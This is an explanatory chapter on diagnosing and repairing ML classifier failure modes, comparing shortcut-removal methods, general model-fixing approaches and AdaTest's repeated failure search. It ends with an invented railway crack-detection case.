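| No access to the weights | Changing the prompt or the surrounding software | The model keeps the fault and errs again in other software |
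| A way to recognise the failure mode during use | Having the model abstain and pass the input to a person | Some cases slip through, and false alarms take up people's time |
| None of these, or no repair that passes the test | Restricting use to conditions where the model works | Users forget or ignore the restriction |

Abstaining can remove most of the errors without changing the model, but people then have to review the skipped images. Suppose 2% of a classifier's images show snow and it gets 40% of those wrong, which makes 80 errors in 10,000 images. Abstaining whenever a snow detector flags an image would reduce these to about 8 if the detector catches 90% of snowy images. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other images, people have to review 670 images, of which 490 contain no snow.

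### Five repairs for a known shortcut

Researchers usually test their own repair on their own choice of data, which makes published scores hard to compare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five repairs to the same faulty image classifiers:

- group DRO
- deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer
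- P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from the activations
- RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network to respond less to that direction
- counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the repair with generated images that Bender and colleagues tested in 2025

They used the five tasks from that earlier paper, four of them in two versions. Except in the follicle data, each rare group had only 8 training images and 2 validation images. The table shows the average results over the nine versions, in per cent, for repairs that used correct group labels, which CFKD doesn't need.

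| Repair | Mean accuracy of the four groups | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest change in the mean (points) | Times ranked first by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 | – | – |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | −1.2 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | −0.3 | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 6 |

The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Bender helped invent it, and its "teacher" again had balanced data that the other repairs did not receive. Its scores on five of the nine versions match those in the 2025 paper, so they do not independently confirm the earlier results.

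DFR was at a disadvantage because the researchers, to give every repair the same data, had it reuse 32 training images instead of new ones. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so DFR had almost nothing to learn from. DFR came second on the follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Like DFR, CFKD retrained only the last layer in this study, so its 15-point lead probably comes mostly from the additional images.

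CFKD clearly failed on only one version of the cancer data, where it left mean accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated images but could not tell what was wrong with them.

The small validation sets made it hard to choose settings. A model that is right on half of a rare group will classify both of the group's validation images correctly a quarter of the time, so a search through many settings will turn up several that look perfect by luck. Even on the follicles, which had more validation images, the settings chosen for P-ClArC gave 76.6% on the test data, while a rejected alternative would have given 81.1%. Group DRO and DFR have few settings, which limits this problem.

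The researchers also tried to infer the group labels with SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and often had to draw the clusters by hand. Only 6 of the 30 images they assigned to one rare group in the smiling data belonged there. With inferred labels, RR-ClArC lowered the follicle classifier's score from 72.5% before the repair to 68.8%.

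### Sixteen repairs for errors in general

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods from software engineering. These methods start from a collection of the model's errors, without a description of the failure mode. The study used five image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and networks with 8 to 249 layers. It used separate images for repair, for choosing settings and for the final test. The table gives averages for three kinds of method.

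| What the method changes | Methods | Methods that worked on all five datasets | Original errors corrected (%) | Relative change in accuracy (%) | New errors (% of test images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, through training | 6 | 3 | 14.8 | +0.17 | 1.94 |
| Chosen layers | 2 | 0 | 6.0 | −0.50 | 0.94 |
| Chosen neurons | 8 | 5 | 7.3 | −1.01 | 1.72 |

(The paper's printed formula for corrected errors divides by all test images, but some of its figures are possible only as shares of the original errors.)

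Most of these repairs achieved little. Methods corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset, and in 10 of those 11 the method trained the whole network. Apricot, which adjusts the weights with the help of 20 extra networks, corrected over 70% of errors on handwritten digits but only 2.6% on a harder dataset with a larger network. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small models better, but the larger models were also tested on harder tasks, so size may not be the only reason.

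Side effects and running times differed between methods. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, was among the best for accuracy, but it made models easier to fool with tiny deliberate changes to an image. On photographs of faces, 3M-DNN, which changes chosen layers, worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while INNER, which changes chosen neurons, improved it by 34%. On CIFAR-10, Apricot took 227 hours, while FSGMix, which fine-tunes on extra altered images, took 13 minutes. Combining the predictions of the original and repaired models reduced some side effects, but it requires running both models.

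Both studies found that no repair was best everywhere and that a repair could improve one measure while worsening another. Their results seem to conflict on whether narrow changes work better than retraining the whole network. In Delzer and Bender's study, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which target a single direction in the activations, did better on average than group DRO, which retrains the whole network. In the larger study, methods that changed only chosen layers or neurons did worse than full retraining. The results probably differ because Delzer and Bender specified which images contained the shortcut, whereas the methods in the larger study had to locate the fault from assorted errors. If so, a narrow repair is a reasonable choice only after a good diagnosis.

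### Why the search has to start again

A list of failures found before a repair can be misleading afterwards, because the repair may introduce new errors. On CIFAR-10, the original network made about 1,378 errors per 10,000 images. I-REPAIR, a method that changes chosen neurons, corrected about 270 of them but introduced 736 new ones. An engineer who retested only the old failures would have seen 20% of them corrected, although the total number of errors had risen by a third.

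*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool for searching for failures again after each repair. GPT-3 writes test sentences similar to those that the tested model has failed or nearly failed. A person keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. The engineer fine-tunes the tested model on these sentences, then searches again.

One model classified neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented person", as negative. After fine-tuning on such failures, it often classified even strong opinions, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. The next search found this new error, and another round of fine-tuning corrected it.

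To measure the benefit, the researchers repaired two RoBERTa models, one that detected duplicate questions and one that classified opinions. They tested the models on existing collections of topics, counting a topic as failed if the error rate was above 20%. Before repair, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the opinion model failed 11 of 39. For six of the failed topics in each task, they compared 50 examples made from templates with examples from AdaTest. They repeated the AdaTest search until new failures became hard to find, which took an average of 2.8 rounds for duplicate questions and 3.8 for opinions, and produced about 42 and 56 examples per topic.

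AdaTest usually repaired the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. The template examples often broke other topics, and AdaTest examples from the first round alone did too. That first-round result is the best evidence that the later rounds mattered. The next table gives accuracy in per cent after training on all six topics.

| Test | Original | Template examples | AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
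| Duplicate questions, familiar data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, difficult pairs from another dataset | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Opinions, familiar data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Opinions, another dataset | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The template examples would have looked nearly harmless on familiar data, although they cost 11.5 points on the difficult pairs.

A company team also used AdaTest on a model that detected tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested the model with templates and trained it on sentences from GPT-3. Three hours of repeated repair raised its F1 score, which reflects both missed tasks and false alarms, from about 66 to 77 on two new datasets. After one round taught the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it also treated "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, and the next round corrected this.

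These models are old, and a person decided when to stop by judging that failures had become hard to find. An engineer can make that decision less subjective by giving each search the same amount of time and setting a failure rate above which the model needs another repair.

### Repairing one failure or a whole condition

Developers who search repeatedly must still decide how much to repair each time. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argue against correcting failures one by one as users report them. Their example is a car with automated driving that hit a parked fire engine in 2023. They know of no reports of later crashes into fire engines, so they infer that the maker probably corrected that particular situation. In 2025 the same system failed near a stopped school bus, which they take as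 a sign that the underlying weakness remained. A broader repair would have covered public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the paper gives no direct evidence of what the maker repaired. The paper also calls the second event a crash, but according to the headline of the article it cites, the car knocked down "kid-sized dummies".

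Chang and colleagues propose building a "test space", a structured description of the conditions in which the system has to work. Engineers would draw these conditions from sources such as safety requirements and driving handbooks, perhaps with a language model's help. They would then link each reported failure to its conditions, such as poor visibility or flashing lights, and look for conditions in which the system is weak. AdaTest's topics are a simple version of a test space. Chang and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to decide whether a weakness calls for new data or a different model.

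They support the argument with a simple calculation. Suppose M situations would each cause an error, and one situation comes up at random in each round of maintenance. A narrow repair succeeds with probability p. When s situations remain unrepaired, the chance of meeting one and repairing it is (s/M) × p, so the average wait is M/(s × p) rounds. Adding the waits for every s from M down to 1 gives

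rounds with narrow repairs = (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

If the situations fall into K equal groups, and a broad repair corrects a whole group with probability q, the same reasoning gives

rounds with broad repairs = (K/q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

With 1,000 situations in 100 groups, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, narrow repairs take about 15,000 rounds and broad ones about 5,200, even though each broad repair is only one-fifth as likely to succeed. But if the situations have nothing in common, so that K is also 1,000, broad repairs take about 75,000 rounds. The paper says that even in this case the backlog of known errors would be no worse than with narrow repairs. However, it also assumes that broad repairs are less likely to succeed, and under that assumption its own formula gives a larger backlog.

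The calculation also assumes that repairs never introduce new errors. You et al. found that methods that changed a network more tended to introduce more new errors, so this assumption may favour broad repairs. The paper has no experiment that resolves this.

Chang and colleagues accept that quick, narrow repairs are sometimes appropriate. They take little effort, and an urgent failure may need one immediately. They may be enough when the possible errors are few or share no common cause, or when a broad repair is far harder. A quick repair can also limit the harm while engineers work on a broader one, provided they keep some of the reported failures out of the repair set for testing.

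### An invented case, from diagnosis to release

In this invented case, a railway company uses a classifier to find cracks in photographs of concrete sleepers, the beams under the rails. A search turns up 60 apparent missed cracks, mostly on wet sleepers. Inspectors check the labels and find that 12 of the 60 sleepers have no crack. As a quick fix, the company sends all photographs of wet sleepers, about one in five of the total, to inspectors.

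The team then collects fresh photographs of cracked sleepers, 200 taken in rain and 200 in dry weather. The classifier misses 70 of the wet cracks (35%) and 16 of the dry ones (8%), so the failure mode is real. In the training data, 10% of dry sleepers have cracks but only 1% of wet ones do, which suggests that the model uses water as evidence that a sleeper is sound. The team hoses down 100 cracked sleepers that the model had classified correctly and rephotographs them. The model classifies 24 of them as sound. When the team rephotographs another 100 without hosing them, only 2 classifications change.

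Before making a repair, the team collects two test sets, A for comparing repairs and B for the release decision. Each contains 300 cracked and 500 sound railway sleepers in rain, and the same numbers in dry weather. Results on set B must show with 95% confidence that the repaired model misses at most 12% of cracks in rain, and that its miss rate on cracks in dry weather has risen by at most 3 percentage points.

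The company has 600 held-out photographs balanced across the four groups, so the team first retrains the last layer. This reduces the misses but doesn't remove the shortcut. Water is an easy cue to edit, so the team photographs 500 other sleepers, half of them cracked, before and after hosing. The team then fine-tunes the original network on these counterfactual pairs and on ordinary photographs. The table gives the number of errors on set A, and the last row shows the results of repeating the hosing test.

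| Test | Original | New last layer | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cracks, wet (of 300) | 105 | 48 | 21 |
| Missed cracks, dry (of 300) | 24 | 27 | 26 |
| False alarms, wet (of 500) | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| False alarms, dry (of 500) | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Answers changed by hosing (of 100) | 24 | 11 | 3 |

The team spends a day searching for failures of the model trained on pairs, and finds that it often reports cracks in sound sleepers with rust streaks. On 100 new photographs of such sleepers, the original model raises 3 false alarms and the repaired one 21. The problem did not show up on set A because few of its sleepers have rust streaks. Water runs out of cracks in dark lines, so the model has probably learned to treat any dark line as a crack. The team adds photographs of 150 cracked and 150 sound sleepers with streaks and fine-tunes again. On another 100 sound sleepers with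 streaks, the new model raises 5 false alarms. The team searches for another day and finds only scattered errors.

The team then opens set B. The final model misses 24 of the 300 wet cracks, or 8%, with an upper limit of about 11%. It misses 27 dry cracks, compared with 25 for the original model. It finds 5 that the original missed but misses 7 that the original found. The miss rate on dry cracks rises by 0.7 points, with an upper limit of about 2.6, so the model meets both requirements. False alarms rise from 11 to 20 on wet sleepers and from 10 to 12 on dry ones.

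If 2% of sleepers have cracks, the original model on its own would miss about 27 cracks in every 10,000 photographs and raise 200 false alarms. The repaired model would miss about 18 and raise 267. Under the quick fix, which is still in place, inspectors look at every wet sleeper, and only about 13 cracks go unnoticed, assuming the inspectors miss none. Replacing the quick fix with the repaired model would avoid about 1,850 inspections per 10,000 photographs but miss four or five more cracks.

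The company therefore releases the repaired model on its slower lines. On the high-speed line, where a missed crack is most dangerous, inspectors still check every wet sleeper. The company also stops using the model whenever snow covers the track, because neither test set contains snow.
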